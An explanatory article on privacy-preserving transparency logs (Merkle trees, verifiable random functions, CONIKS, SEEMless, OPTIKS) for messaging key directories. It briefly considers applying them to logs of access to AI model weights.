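# Privacy-preserving transparency logs: from CONIKS to WhatsApp, Apple and Signal, and whether they could cover access to AI model weights

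## What an append-only log proves and what it gives away

A transparency log is a record that its operator can only add to, structured so that outsiders can detect any change to existing entries. The first widely used logs served the web and published every entry. Since 2015, researchers and messaging companies have adapted the idea to entries that outsiders can check but not read. WhatsApp, Apple's iMessage and Signal now run such logs for their users' encryption keys, a practice known as key transparency.

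In an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. But before a device can send a message to Alice, it needs her public key, which it gets from the company's server. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, describes how a dishonest operator could attach a key it created to Alice's account, then read her messages or pose as her without her knowledge. Outsiders want proof that this has not happened, and the company wants to provide it without publishing a list of its customers.

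An AI developer is in a similar position with its model weights, which are its models' trained parameters. A developer that records which people and systems read, copied, moved or loaded the weights could quietly alter that record after a theft, or after an access it didn't want to explain. The methods of key transparency might let outsiders check the record, but the developer would have to use them without revealing its staff, infrastructure and working patterns to those outsiders.

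### A tree of hashes

Append-only logs rely on hash functions. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length value (32 bytes for the common SHA-256). It is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone with the published hash of a file can therefore detect a change to the file, but checking even one line this way requires the whole file.

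A Merkle tree removes that difficulty by hashing in pairs. Take a log with four entries, e0 to e3. In the version that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify in *RFC 9162*, the operator hashes each entry into a leaf, then hashes neighbouring leaves together, and goes on until one value is left, the root. With || for joining two strings end to end:

```
             root = H(1 || g || h)
              /              \
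    g = H(1 || a || b)    h = H(1 || c || d)
       /      \              /      \
      a        b            c        d
      |        |            |        |
      e0       e1           e2       e3

      a = H(0 || e0), and likewise b, c and d
```

The leading 0 and 1 distinguish the two kinds of hash. Without them, an operator could pass off the string a || b as an entry.

An inclusion proof for e2 consists of two hashes, d and g. The checker hashes e2 to get c, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and compares the result with the root. If they match, e2 is in the log, because a different entry could produce the same root only through a hash collision. The proof grows much more slowly than the log, and for a billion entries it is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

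An append-only proof connects an old root of the log to a new one. Suppose a checker saw the log when it held only e0, e1 and e2, and its root was H(1 || g || c). The operator now sends c, d and g. The checker rebuilds the old root from g and c, and the new one from g, c and d. Because both calculations use the same g and c, the first three entries must be the same in both versions. If the operator had rewritten e1 in the meantime, b and therefore g would have changed, and no single g would fit both roots. For a log of n entries, Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of log₂(n) + 1 hashes, rounded up, but the proof is often shorter. Proving that their example log grew from four entries to seven takes one hash, because the old tree is the left half of the new one.

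Checking an append-only proof involves only hashes, so in principle someone can check a log without reading its entries.

### Two versions of the same log

Neither proof rules out a split view, in which the operator shows different versions of the log to different people. For example, the operator could keep two trees, showing Alice one in which e2 is her true key and Bob one in which e2 is a key the operator made. As long as the operator only appends to each tree, every proof from either tree checks out, and neither Alice nor Bob can detect the split alone.

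The operator signs each root together with the version's size or number. If it signs two different roots for the same version, anyone who sees both can verify the conflict, and the operator cannot deny signing them. It also cannot merge the branches later, because no append-only proof can connect Bob's root to any later root on Alice's branch. The operator therefore has to keep Alice and Bob on separate branches permanently.

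Somebody has to compare the roots, however, and McMillion lists several ways to do it. An outside party can follow the log and countersign its roots, which works as long as that party does not collude with the operator. A user can request the current root over an anonymous channel and check it against the root she gets when logged in. An operator that has forked the log will eventually show her the wrong branch, because it does not know who is asking. Users can also compare roots directly, such as by scanning a QR code, but this protects everyone only if chains of comparisons link all the users. Laurie and colleagues define no method for sharing roots in the older web specification, and they accept that without one, people have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

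Their system, Certificate Transparency, is the standard example of a fully public log. Certification authorities issue certificates that vouch for websites, and a certificate issued to the wrong party lets an impostor pass for the real site. The authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs, and anyone can download all the entries and look for certificates that should not exist. Laurie and colleagues note that the logs also disclose domain names that would otherwise be hard to find, and that part of a name may reveal the software behind it, which helps an attacker choose targets. Most websites can tolerate this, but a list of a messenger's customers is more sensitive, and so is a list of the engineers who handle a developer's weights.

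### Why hashing a name does not hide it

The obvious fix, publishing H(name) in place of the name, fails whenever the list of possible names is short enough to go through. Reversing a hash is infeasible, but an attacker can use a dictionary attack, hashing every name that might be in the log and looking for matches.

There are few enough valid mobile numbers that a computer can quickly hash them all. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues started with the official numbering plans, which allow about 52 trillion phone numbers worldwide. Keeping only mobile numbers left 758 billion, and removing those that a Google software library or WhatsApp's registration check rejected left 118 billion. A consumer graphics card hashed all 118 billion in under 150 seconds, or nearly 800 million a second.

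Staff names are even easier to recover. An access log might file each entry under a label made of an employee's name and a running counter. If an outsider lists 5,000 possible employees and tries 10,000 counter values for each, she has 50 million labels to hash, which the same card would finish in less than a tenth of a second. A longer hash would not slow her down much, because there are so few names to try.

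What stands under a label can be just as guessable. An access record may say little more than "read" or "copied". For these contents there is a simple remedy, a commitment: a value that fixes a hidden message now and lets its maker reveal it later. To commit to a message m, the operator picks a long random string r, say of 32 bytes, and publishes

C = H(r || m).

To open the commitment, the operator reveals r and m, and the recipient recomputes the hash. A commitment must be both hiding and binding. It is hiding if C reveals nothing about m. Here, someone who guesses m correctly cannot confirm the guess without also guessing r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. It is binding if the operator cannot later open C as a different message, which would require a second pair r′ and m′ with the same hash, a collision. *Commitment Schemes* (2010), lecture slides from the University of Tartu, gets binding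 from a collision-resistant hash of m alone. The random string r is added for hiding, which also requires somewhat more of H than collision resistance, because H has to behave much like a random function.

### Hiding the label

Commitments do not work for labels. If the operator filed each entry under a freshly randomized hash of the name, it could put two entries for Alice into the same tree and open one to Bob and the other to Alice. Alice and Bob would hold the same root, so comparing roots would not expose the duplicate. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015), the design with which key transparency began, gives this as the reason the disguise for a name has to be deterministic, so that each name leads to exactly one place in the tree. Outsiders must still be unable to work out which place that is.

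A verifiable random function, or VRF, does both. *RFC 9381* describes it as the public-key counterpart of a keyed hash, in which only the holder of the secret key can compute the result but anyone can check it. It consists of three algorithms.

- Key generation produces a secret key SK, which the operator keeps, and a public key PK, which it publishes.
- Prove takes SK and a label and produces an output β together with a proof π.
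- Verify takes PK, the label and π, and returns β if the proof is valid and "invalid" if it is not.

Uniqueness means that nobody, not even the operator, who knows SK, can find valid proofs of two different outputs for the same public key and label. Pseudorandomness means that β looks like a random string to anyone who has neither SK nor the proof for that label, even after seeing outputs and proofs for many other labels. Publishing the key settles every output in advance. This is desirable for a log, but Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, count it as a defect of VRFs because someone running a lottery could collude with the key-holder.

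The version of the function in general use works on an elliptic curve, which for present purposes is a large set of points that one can add together. Starting from a fixed public point B, it is easy to compute x·B (B added to itself x times) and infeasible to recover x from the result. The operator's secret is a number x, and its public key is the point Y = x·B. To prove the output for a label, it goes through these steps:

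1. Hash the label to a point on the curve. Call this point P.
2. Compute Γ = x·P. In other words Γ = x·H(label), with a hash that lands on the curve.
3. Derive a secret one-time number k from the secret key and P.
4. Compute c, a 16-byte hash of the five points Y, P, Γ, k·B and k·P.
5. Compute s = k + c·x, modulo q, the number of points in the group.
6. Send π = (Γ, c, s). The output β is a hash of Γ, after multiplication by a small constant that depends on the curve.

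The triple must show that Y = x·B and Γ = x·P for the same x, without disclosing x. The checker hashes the label to get P, computes U = s·B − c·Y and V = s·P − c·Γ, and accepts if hashing Y, P, Γ, U and V gives c again. If the proof was computed correctly, the terms in x cancel, leaving U = k·B and V = k·P, the same points the prover used to compute c.

Now suppose the operator wants a false output and uses Γ = x′·P, where x′ differs from x. Because c is a hash of U and V, the operator has to choose U = u·B and V = v·P before it knows c. Both equations then hold only if u + c·x = v + c·x′, which is true for exactly one value of c. The hash equals that value about once in 2¹²⁸ attempts.

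On a common curve, edwards25519, the whole proof takes 80 bytes. Papadopoulos, Wessels and colleagues adapted this construction from an older protocol by Chaum and Pedersen and proved it secure. Its pseudorandomness rests on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, roughly that x·P looks like a random point to someone who knows only B, x·B and P. Their paper, *Making NSEC5 Practical for DNSSEC*, also explains that an ordinary ECDSA signature cannot replace the VRF because the signer can make any number of valid signatures on the same message, so the output would not be unique. An earlier elliptic-curve design, which Google's Key Transparency project had adopted, had a flaw that let a dishonest key-holder break uniqueness. Its maintainers corrected the flaw only after Papadopoulos and colleagues pointed it out.

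Goldberg and colleagues warn of several ways the scheme can leak information. Anyone who learns k can solve step 5 for x, which removes the disguise from every label. The simplest way to hash a label to a point is to try counter values until the result lies on the curve, but the number of tries depends on the label, so the running time leaks a little about it. More important for a log, the proof does not hide the label. Anyone with π and the public key can test guesses offline, just as with a plain hash. The operator can therefore publish β, but it should send π only to people who already know the label they are asking about.

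The same idea was used earlier to stop attackers from listing internet domain names. DNSSEC, the system that authenticates answers about domain names, also has to prove that a name does not exist. One of its methods, NSEC3, signs pairs of neighbouring hashes of existing names to show that a missing name's hash falls between them. An attacker can collect these pairs with a modest number of queries and then run an offline dictionary attack to list the names in the zone. Goldberg, Naor and colleagues (2015) proposed NSEC5, which in effect replaces the plain hash with a VRF. They also proved that any server that authenticates its denials and prevents this kind of listing must do some new cryptographic computation when queries come in.

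A VRF does not stop people from finding out who is registered by querying the service. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) reports that researchers confirmed 3.5 billion registered numbers by querying WhatsApp's contact lookup at 7,000 numbers a second per session, and that WhatsApp blocked neither their accounts nor their internet address. Even at that rate, a single session would need about 195 days to check the 118 billion candidates that a graphics card can hash in 150 seconds. An operator can also limit queries or require a login, but it can't control what people compute on their own machines.

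### A fixed place for every label

The tree in the earlier example lists entries in order of arrival. This order suits an append-only proof, but showing that the log holds nothing under "Carol" would require checking every entry. In a prefix tree, the label determines an entry's position. The operator computes the label's VRF output and follows its bits down from the top of the tree, going left at each 0 and right at each 1, until no other entry shares the path.

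Four labels might have outputs that begin 001, 010, 110 and 111. The first two differ at the second bit, so their leaves are at 00 and 01. The other two both begin with 11, so their leaves are one level deeper, at 110 and 111. No output begins with 10, so the operator puts a special hash for an empty node there. As before, each parent is the hash of its children, and the top hash is the root. An inclusion proof is again the list of sibling hashes along the path, and it contains about as many hashes as in the earlier tree.

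If Carol's output begins 100, the operator proves her absence by showing the empty node at 10 and the hashes that connect it to the root. The VRF proof guarantees that her entry could not be anywhere else in the tree. If Dan's output begins 000, his path ends at the leaf at 00, and the operator shows that this leaf belongs to an output beginning 001. If Dan were in the log, the two entries would be in separate leaves one level down, at 000 and 001.

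Dan has learned that some label has an output beginning 001. With plain hashes, he could try names on his own computer until one matched. Melara and colleagues introduced their keyed index to prevent this. With a VRF, he cannot identify the neighbour from those bits. The leaf holds a commitment instead of the readable contents, so a successful lookup returns the VRF proof for the label, the path to the root, and the random string that opens the commitment.

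New entries are scattered across the prefix tree, so the short append-only proof used for the chronological tree no longer works. If the log forbids overwriting, a checker can take the new entries one at a time, confirm that each position was empty under the old root, and recompute the new root with the entries in place. An update to Alice's key then has to go under a new label, such as her name with a version number. The work grows with the number of additions, and the checker sees how many there were and when they arrived, even if every name and value stays hidden.

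### Who checks what

None of these proofs shows that an entry is true. An operator can insert a false key under Alice's label and still produce a valid VRF proof, a valid path and a root that everyone agrees on. Certificate Transparency has the same limit. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not detect bad certificates themselves and depend on domain owners to look for them.

Key transparency therefore divides the checking between an auditor and the label owner. The auditor, an outside party with no access to names or keys, checks that each new version of the log keeps everything in the previous one, and usually signs the root so that users can tell they are all looking at the same log. The auditor cannot judge whether the key filed under Alice's label is really hers. That falls to the label owner, whom McMillion defines as the user who either initiates every change to the label's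 value or must be told of every change. In practice, Alice's phone periodically looks up her label in the background and flags any key it did not create. Bob's phone could not do this for her because it cannot tell a false key from the key on a new phone Alice has just bought.

Both checks are needed. A false key can sit in a correctly kept log for years if Alice never looks. Even if she looks regularly, the operator may be showing her a version of the log made only for her if nobody compares roots.

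In a log of access to model weights, the natural label owner is the employee or system named in the entry. If an entry under an engineer's name records that she copied the weights on a day she was on holiday, she can object, much as Alice can object to a key she does not recognize. An access that the developer never logged is harder to detect, because it has no label whose owner could dispute it, and the auditor's check that the log is append-only still passes.

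## CONIKS: the 2015 design for a directory that hides its users

Certificate Transparency was already running when Melara and colleagues designed CONIKS, but it was a poor fit for messaging because finding a false entry means searching the whole log. A bank might pay someone to do that, but few people would pay for someone to monitor their chat key. Most of the hundreds of thousands of email providers and messaging apps are also too small to attract independent monitors. CONIKS lets each user's device check that user's entry with a short proof, while hiding everyone else's.

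The design assumes that the provider, the company that runs the messaging service and its directory of keys, may be malicious but has a reputation to protect. Such a provider will hand out a false key only if it expects not to be caught. CONIKS makes detection likely, but it cannot stop a provider willing to attack its users openly. Users also cannot tell whether a provider acted on its own or under a government order, because the false key looks the same either way. Melara and colleagues suggest that the log might help a provider fight such an order in the United States, because obeying would create public evidence that harms its reputation, though they note that legal experts disagree about this.

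The user also needs at least one device with a fairly accurate clock and safe storage for the results of earlier checks. She needs network access that the provider cannot block, or she could discover a false key and have no way to tell anyone.

### The directory and its signed roots

CONIKS keeps its users in a prefix tree of the kind described above. The label is a username, and its position in the tree, the "private index", is

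i = H(VUF(name)).

VUF stands for verifiable unpredictable function, a weaker form of the VRF. Nobody can predict its output without the secret key, but the output need not look random, and someone who sees it might be able to work back to the name. The outer hash is meant to prevent that, because other people's proofs reveal parts of the positions.

Melara and colleagues chose a VUF for the published paper because the directory only needs positions that outsiders cannot predict. Any deterministic signature scheme, including classic RSA, can supply a VUF. The Schnorr signatures that CONIKS uses for its roots cannot because, as with ECDSA, one message has many valid signatures. Melara and colleagues therefore described a separate construction for elliptic curves, essentially the Γ = x·H(label) scheme above, which is already a full VRF. In a revised version, they replaced the VUF with a VRF.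 They gave no reason in their revision note, but the change was small because their curve construction already met the stronger definition. A VRF also guarantees output that looks random, whereas a VUF relies on the outer hash for this.

That construction had the uniqueness flaw already mentioned, which came from an earlier paper on ring signatures. In the notation used above, the prover computes c by hashing several points, and the output Γ has to be one of them. The copied scheme left Γ out, so a dishonest provider could fix c first and choose Γ afterwards. It would pick any number w, hash k·B and w·P to get c, and compute s = k + c·x as usual. The checker's second equation, s·P − c·Γ = w·P, then has the solution

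Γ = ((s − w)/c)·P,

with the division done modulo q. Each w other than k gives a false Γ with a valid proof, so the provider could have given Alice several positions in the same tree. Goldberg and Reyzin found the error in March 2017, as Franklin and Zhang acknowledge in *Unique Ring Signatures*, the paper it came from. Melara and colleagues corrected their own version the following month.

At each occupied position, the tree holds a leaf:

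leaf = H(k_leaf || k_n || i || ℓ || commit(name || keys)).

The constant k_leaf marks the node as a leaf, k_n is a random value for the whole tree, and ℓ is the leaf's depth. Together with the index i, they tie the hash to one place in one tree, so a provider looking for hash collisions has to attack each place separately. The commitment includes Alice's name as well as her keys because a provider that maliciously chooses its secret key might be able to make two usernames share an index. With the name in the leaf, only one of those usernames can be valid.

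Once per epoch, the provider signs the root along with some other information. The result is a signed tree root, or STR:

STR_t = Sign(t || t_prev || root_t || H(STR_prev) || P).

Here t and t_prev are the numbers of the current and previous epochs, and P summarizes the provider's current policies, such as the public key for checking positions and the time of the next epoch. Each signed root contains a hash of the previous one, so the latest root commits to the whole series, and a provider that splits the chain cannot merge the branches again.

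This chain of signed roots is append-only, but the tree underneath is not, because Alice's entry stays in the same position and a new key replaces the old one. An auditor checks only a signature and a hash for each epoch. It sees neither the entries nor the number of changes, so it would not detect the provider replacing every key in the directory overnight. Alice's own device has to detect a false key, and it has to check every epoch, since a key that is posted for an hour and then removed appears only in that hour's tree.

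### One key, from registration to audit

Suppose that a provider publishes a new version of its directory every hour, and that Alice signs up at 10:20. Her device generates a key pair and sends the public key to the provider with her chosen username. The next version is 40 minutes away, but Alice wants to send messages now. If the name is free, the provider gives her a temporary binding,

TB = Sign(STR_t, i, k),

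which contains the latest signed root, her index and her new key k. It is a signed promise to add the key to the next version. At 11:00 her device checks that the key is there, and if it isn't, Alice can prove that the provider broke its promise. In CONIKS's *Research*, a list of open problems, the project's developers concede that temporary bindings do not stop a provider from showing different people different versions.

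When Bob wants to write to Alice, his device looks up her key and checks the proofs that come with it against the current signed root.

Alice's device checks her entry for false keys every epoch. After a week offline, it has to check every epoch it missed.

If Alice's device finds a false key, a setting determines what she can prove. By default, the provider accepts key changes that the old key has not signed, so that people who lose their phones can get back into their accounts with a password. A dishonest provider can then insert a false key and claim that Alice asked for it, and she cannot prove that she didn't. Under the strict setting, the old key must sign every change, and other people's devices reject a new key without that signature. A user who chooses this setting and loses her only key can never recover her username.

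Finally, Alice and Bob have to make sure they are looking at the same directory. The CONIKS design has providers audit one another, although any third party can join in. At the start of each epoch, every provider sends its signed root to the others, which check the signature and confirm that the hash inside matches the root they saw before. This takes less than a kilobyte of storage per provider. Each user's device then asks a few randomly chosen auditors which root they received. If it finds two different signed roots for the same epoch, it sends them to every auditor it can reach.

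An appendix to the paper works out how many auditors to ask. Suppose that the provider shows root A to Alice and to a fraction f of the auditors, and root B to Bob and the remaining auditors. If Alice asks k auditors, she misses the split only when all of them hold root A, which has probability f^k. Bob misses it with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that both miss it is

(f(1 − f))^k ≤ (1/4)^k,

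and the provider does best by dividing the auditors evenly. With five checks each, Alice and Bob fail about once in 1,024 attempts, so they catch the split with a probability of 99.9%.

Auditors might also collude with the provider, telling Alice that they saw A and Bob that they saw B. If a proportion p of them do this, the chance that Alice and Bob miss the split is at most ((1 + p)/2)^(2k). With five checks each, they still detect it with a probability of 99.7% if a tenth of the auditors collude, and about 94% if half do. If they can agree on one auditor that both trust, a single check each is enough. The calculation assumes that there are plenty of auditors to choose from.

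### What the checks cost

Melara and colleagues based their estimates on a very large provider with 2³² users, about 4.3 billion. They assumed hourly epochs and that up to 1% of users add or change a key each day, which comes to about 2²¹ changes, or 2.1 million, per epoch. With elliptic-curve signatures, a user's device downloads the following:

| Task | Contents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one key | 33 hashes of 32 bytes, a 96-byte proof of the index and a 64-byte signature | 1,216 bytes |
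| Monitor one's own key for a day | 24 × (a 64-byte signature and 21 hashes of 32 bytes) | 17,664 bytes |
| Audit one provider for a day | 24 × (a 64-byte signature, a 32-byte root and an 8-byte timestamp) | 2,496 bytes |

Monitoring takes 21 hashes per epoch, compared with 33 for a lookup, because the device already has the previous path and needs only the hashes that changed. When 2²¹ changes fall at random across the tree, they alter roughly the top 21 hashes on any path. For a directory of 10 million users, a laptop verified a path in about 0.16 milliseconds and a signature in about 0.4 milliseconds.

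These amounts are small for a phone, but they add up for the provider, which would send out about 76 terabytes a day if all 4.3 billion users monitored their keys. Shorter epochs would reduce the need for temporary bindings but increase the traffic. With a new version every minute, each epoch would contain about 2¹⁵ changes, and each user would download around 780 kilobytes a day.

Melara and colleagues inserted 1,000 entries into a tree of 10 million users on a single machine, and recomputing the tree took 2.6 seconds on average. They describe 1,000 as roughly three times the expected load per epoch. At their rate of 1% a day, however, 10 million users would make about 4,200 changes in a one-hour epoch, so the test covered about a quarter of the load. Even four times 2.6 seconds is a very small part of an hour, and the work is easy to divide among machines. The test also covered only the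 server. The prototype messenger, a plug-in for the chat program Pidgin, did not yet support key changes, which a key directory most needs to handle well.

### What Bob learns about his neighbour

CONIKS proofs do not reveal who else is in the directory. They can, however, reveal when someone whom Bob already knows changes her key, because positions never change. Take a directory with four users, whom the function places as follows:

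```
                 root
               /      \
             0          1
           /   \      /   \
       Alice   Bob  empty   11
        00     01    10    /  \
                        Erin  Frank
                        110    111
```

Bob's proof contains two hashes. One is Alice's leaf, and the other covers the whole right half of the tree. He has looked Alice up before, so he knows that the leaf next to his is hers. If nobody joins or leaves, his device might receive these proofs while it monitors his own key:

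| Epoch | Hash at 00 | Hash at 1 | What Bob can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | r₁ | |
| 2 | a₁ | r₂ | Erin or Frank changed a key, and Alice did not |
| 3 | a₂ | r₂ | Alice changed her key, and Erin and Frank did not |

Bob could learn the same about Alice by looking her up every hour, but the provider can limit or refuse those requests. It cannot leave Alice's hash out of Bob's own proof, because he needs it to recompute the root. Using a new tree-wide value k_n in every epoch would change all the hashes, but that alone would not stop Bob. He knows everything else that went into Alice's leaf from his earlier lookup, so he can recompute her hash with the new value and check whether it matches the one in his proof.

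In a directory of billions, this reveals little, because most of the hashes in Bob's path cover thousands or millions of people and change all the time, and he cannot choose his neighbours. In a directory of a few hundred employees, every hash covers a small group, and Bob can infer from an unchanged hash that nobody in that group did anything.

Melara and colleagues acknowledge the leak and propose reshuffling the tree by adding extra data to the input of the position function, which changes every user's position. The provider would then have to rebuild the whole tree each time. Doing so hourly for 2³² users would mean computing about 1.2 million positions a second. The burden on each user would be smaller. Their old hashes would be useless after each reshuffle, so monitoring would take a full lookup every hour, or about 29 kilobytes a day. Reshuffling less often reduces the load, but Bob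 can then watch Alice's leaf between reshuffles.

### Counting the users from outside

Melara and colleagues also designed CONIKS to let providers hide how many users they have. A provider can add any number of dummy users, which outsiders cannot distinguish from real ones, so the directory reveals only an upper limit on the number of real users. In the summer of 2015, three cryptographers argued on a mailing list about how much this achieves.

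Andres Erbsen of MIT had proposed a rival design in which outside verifiers see every entry in disguised form and check that it changes only in permitted ways. Alice's device could then skip epochs safely, and the provider could publish a new root every few seconds, which would make temporary bindings unnecessary. Trevor Perrin objected that this would reveal more about the user base than CONIKS does. Erbsen (2015), in *Another Take At Public Key Distribution*, replied that CONIKS does not usefully hide statistics about the user base either.

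He argued that an outsider could estimate the number of users from the length of the proofs. The path to an entry continues until no other entry shares it, so in a directory of N users it is about log₂ N steps long. A path of 20 steps suggests about a million users. One path gives only a rough estimate, but the errors average out over many lookups, as they do in HyperLogLog, a standard method for counting distinct items in large data sets. Erbsen calculated that 1,024 lookups, each in a different part of the tree, would give the number of users with an error of about 4%, and that 100 times as many would cut the error to a tenth of that. An outsider cannot choose positions in the tree, but trying names at random would cover all 1,024 parts after about 7,000 lookups. Similar sampling at two times would show how fast the directory is changing.

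Erbsen did not consider this a serious flaw. He thought some leakage of the directory's size was unavoidable, because proofs have to get longer as the number of entries grows, and he recommended adding dummy users as a workaround. If the provider also updated the dummies from time to time, those updates would mask real key changes.

Perrin (2015) answered that dummy entries would work much better in CONIKS than in Erbsen's design. A CONIKS provider could fill its directory up to a constant size, say a billion entries, reshuffle it every epoch and limit the number of lookups. Outsiders would always count a billion entries, whether the provider had 10 million customers or 900 million, and they could not follow any entry from one epoch to the next. In Erbsen's design, the verifiers follow each entry, so the dummies would have to join, change keys and leave as real people do, with enough random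 variation to hide the real trend. Perrin added that this was arguably a minor issue, outweighed by other benefits.

Joseph Bonneau, one of the designers of CONIKS, agreed with Perrin. Bonneau (2015) wrote that CONIKS could completely hide both the size of the directory and its rate of change, but only with all that reshuffling, which becomes burdensome if epochs are short. He also thought that Erbsen's verifiers seemed to rule out reshuffling altogether, because they have to follow each entry's history. If auditors can follow entries, users do not have to check every epoch, but the provider can no longer move the entries around to hide its activity. CONIKS leaves the checking to users' devices and shows auditors almost nothing.

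### Why providers held back

The 2015 paper ends by reporting that several major providers were building key servers based on CONIKS. As of March 2016, Melara had no date for any deployment. She and her colleagues had spent 11 months discussing the design with engineers at Google, Yahoo, Apple and Open Whisper Systems, the developer of Signal. She described the engineers' objections in *Why Making Johnny's Key Management Transparent is So Challenging* (2016), on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP.

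In her view, the biggest obstacle was false alarms. An unexpected key could result from an attack by the provider, or from the user buying a new phone or reinstalling the app. Conflicting roots could result from a split view or from a wrong clock on the user's device. People tend to ignore security warnings, and they would have even more reason to if most were mistaken.

The engineers also worried about blame. The provider signs every root, so it has to answer for any inconsistency, and auditors cannot tell whether the cause was a software bug, a break-in or a single dishonest employee. Customers might then leave for a competitor that had no log and therefore no visible inconsistencies. Better software and secure hardware would reduce the number of errors but would not show who had caused one.

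By default, CONIKS accepts unsigned key changes, a compromise made to allow account recovery. In an early version, only the old key could authorize a new one, so anyone who lost a phone would have lost the account. The engineers asked for a more user-friendly design, which led to the default. They still wanted a way to show clearly who had started a recovery, but CONIKS had none.

Finding auditors was also difficult. Email providers exchange messages with one another and might agree to exchange roots, but iMessage and Signal are closed services with no natural partners, so they would need outside auditors that both the company and its users trusted. The 99.9% detection rate depends on a large pool of auditors, and a closed service might have only one or two. Some providers were also dissatisfied with a system that exposes an attack only after it has happened, even if the delay is short.

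Melara expected smaller services to find adoption easier, and Tor Messenger, a chat program from the Tor anonymity project, was planning to use CONIKS. Among large companies, Google went furthest in public. In January 2017 it released Key Transparency, an open-source prototype that combined ideas from CONIKS and Certificate Transparency. In the announcement, *Security Through Transparency* (2017), Google thanked the CONIKS team, Open Whisper Systems and Yahoo's security engineers, described a future in which many directories would audit one another, and stressed that it was "still very early days". The project's code last changed in July 2021, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, and Google has since archived it.

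## SEEMless, Parakeet and OPTIKS: measuring and reducing what the log leaks

CONIKS gives Alice one permanent place in the tree, where each new key overwrites the last. Her device therefore has to check every epoch, and Bob can sometimes tell from his own proofs when she changes her key. *SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) describes a directory that keeps old keys and puts each new one in a new place. It also defines privacy for such a directory precisely enough to prove that a system provides it. In the paper's experiments, key changes took effect in under a minute, whereas earlier work had proposed an hour.

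A log that hides names and keys can still reveal when each user registered and how often she changes her keys. *Rotatable Zero Knowledge Sets* (Chen, Dodis and colleagues, 2022) calls hiding only the names and keys content privacy, and hiding the registration times and key changes as well metadata privacy. Keybase, an encryption service that has published a key log since 2014, chose to leave such information public, so anyone can see how many devices a user has and how often she reinstalls the app. A business might not want to reveal its customer turnover like this. If the log also covered group membership, it could reveal how a company is organized, which would help someone trying to trick its staff.

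### A new place for every key

SEEMless files each key under a label made of the username and a version number, such as "Alice 1" for her first key and "Alice 2" for her second. The VRF sends these labels to unrelated positions, so outsiders cannot tell that the entries belong to the same person. The server never moves or deletes an entry. It records out-of-date versions in a second tree, the stale tree. When Alice replaces her first key, the server adds "Alice 2" to the main tree and "Alice 1" to the stale tree.

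In the CONIKS example, Bob's leaf was at 01, next to Alice's at 00, and the hash at 00 changed whenever she changed her key. Under SEEMless that hash stays the same, because "Alice 1" is still there. Her new key might land at the empty position 10, which changes only the hash covering the right half of the tree. Bob would see the same thing if Erin's new key or a stranger's first key had landed there.

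Because the server may only add entries, auditors can check every update, and a false key can no longer appear for an hour and then vanish, so Alice can check her keys at any time. Auditors must download more data than in CONIKS, where they download one signed root per epoch. *OPTIKS* (Len, Chase and colleagues, 2024) gives the SEEMless figure as 2(k + k·log₂ n) hashes for k updates to a directory of n keys. For 1,000 updates to a directory of 67 million keys, that is 54,000 hashes, or about 1.7 megabytes.

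Unlike the verifiers in Erbsen's 2015 proposal, SEEMless's auditors cannot follow an account from one key to the next, but they can still count the additions.

### Proving that nothing is missing from a history

Suppose Alice is on her fifth key. Her device checks that versions 1 to 5 are in the main tree with the right contents, and that the server promptly listed versions 1 to 4 as stale. If the server delayed, it could keep giving Bob a key that Alice had replaced after losing her phone.

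The server might also file a false key as "Alice 6" or "Alice 900" and give it to Bob as her latest. Alice can ask for proof that version 6 is absent, but she can't ask about every possible number. SEEMless solves this with markers. Whenever a user's version number reaches a power of two, the server has to file a marker for that power in the main tree. Bob's device accepts a key only with three proofs:

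- The version is in the main tree.
- The version is not in the stale tree.
- The main tree holds the marker for the largest power of two that does not exceed the version number.

"Alice 900" would therefore need the marker for 512. Alice's device asks for proof that versions 6 and 7 and the markers for 8, 16, 32 and so on are absent. It can stop at the number of epochs so far, because a user gets at most one new version per epoch. After a year of one-minute epochs, the last marker to check is the one for 524,288, so the device needs 19 absence proofs, two for versions and 17 for markers.

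Her device also has to confirm that the roots it receives are the ones the auditors checked. SEEMless suggests chaining the roots together by hashes, as CONIKS does, but a device that has been offline then has to download every root it missed, which comes to about 320 kilobytes after a week with 32-byte roots and one-minute epochs. Chen and colleagues put the roots into a chronological Merkle tree instead, so that the newest root commits to all the earlier ones. After a year, the proof that a new root extends an old one takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. This proof covers only the list of roots, so auditors still have to check that each update kept the earlier entries.

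### What a leakage function says

Chase and colleagues define privacy using a leakage function, which lists what each operation may disclose, and a simulator, an imaginary program that receives only this list. The system is private if the simulator can produce proofs that nobody can distinguish from real ones. The real proofs then reveal nothing beyond the leakage, because someone could have produced indistinguishable ones from that list alone.

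In the version that Chen and colleagues use, an observer plays a game. It chooses the names and keys that go into the directory, then requests updates and lookups. Either a real server answers or the simulator does, and the observer has to guess which. The directory is private if

|Pr[guesses "real" when the server answers] − Pr[guesses "real" when the simulator answers]|

is negligible for every observer with realistic computing power. Letting the observer choose the contents makes the test stricter, since the proofs must give nothing away even to someone who knows what to look for.

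Suppose an update adds 1,000 entries. The simulator receives only that number. It picks 1,000 random positions, fills them with meaningless commitments and builds an ordinary tree. If the observer then looks up "Alice 1", the leakage function gives the simulator her key and the epoch in which it was added. The simulator chooses one of that epoch's leaves and makes up a VRF proof and a commitment opening that match it. It can do this because the game lets it control the hash function and decide afterwards what some inputs hash to. A real server can't do this, so its commitments remain binding.

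The simulator runs into trouble when the observer looks up a label that is missing. An absence proof includes the VRF proof for the label, which tells the observer where the entry would go. If the server adds the entry later, the simulator must put it in exactly that place, so the leakage function has to tell it that the label has arrived. According to Chen and colleagues, this is the only such leak in SEEMless's append-only tree: an observer can learn that a label it knew to be missing has since been added. They accept this for key transparency. For their own extension of SEEMless, they write out the whole function:

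| Operation | What it may disclose |
|---|---|
| Lookup of a label that exists | The value, and the epoch in which the server added it |
| Lookup of a missing label | That it is missing |
| Check of an update | The number of new entries, and any new label that the observer has looked up and found missing |

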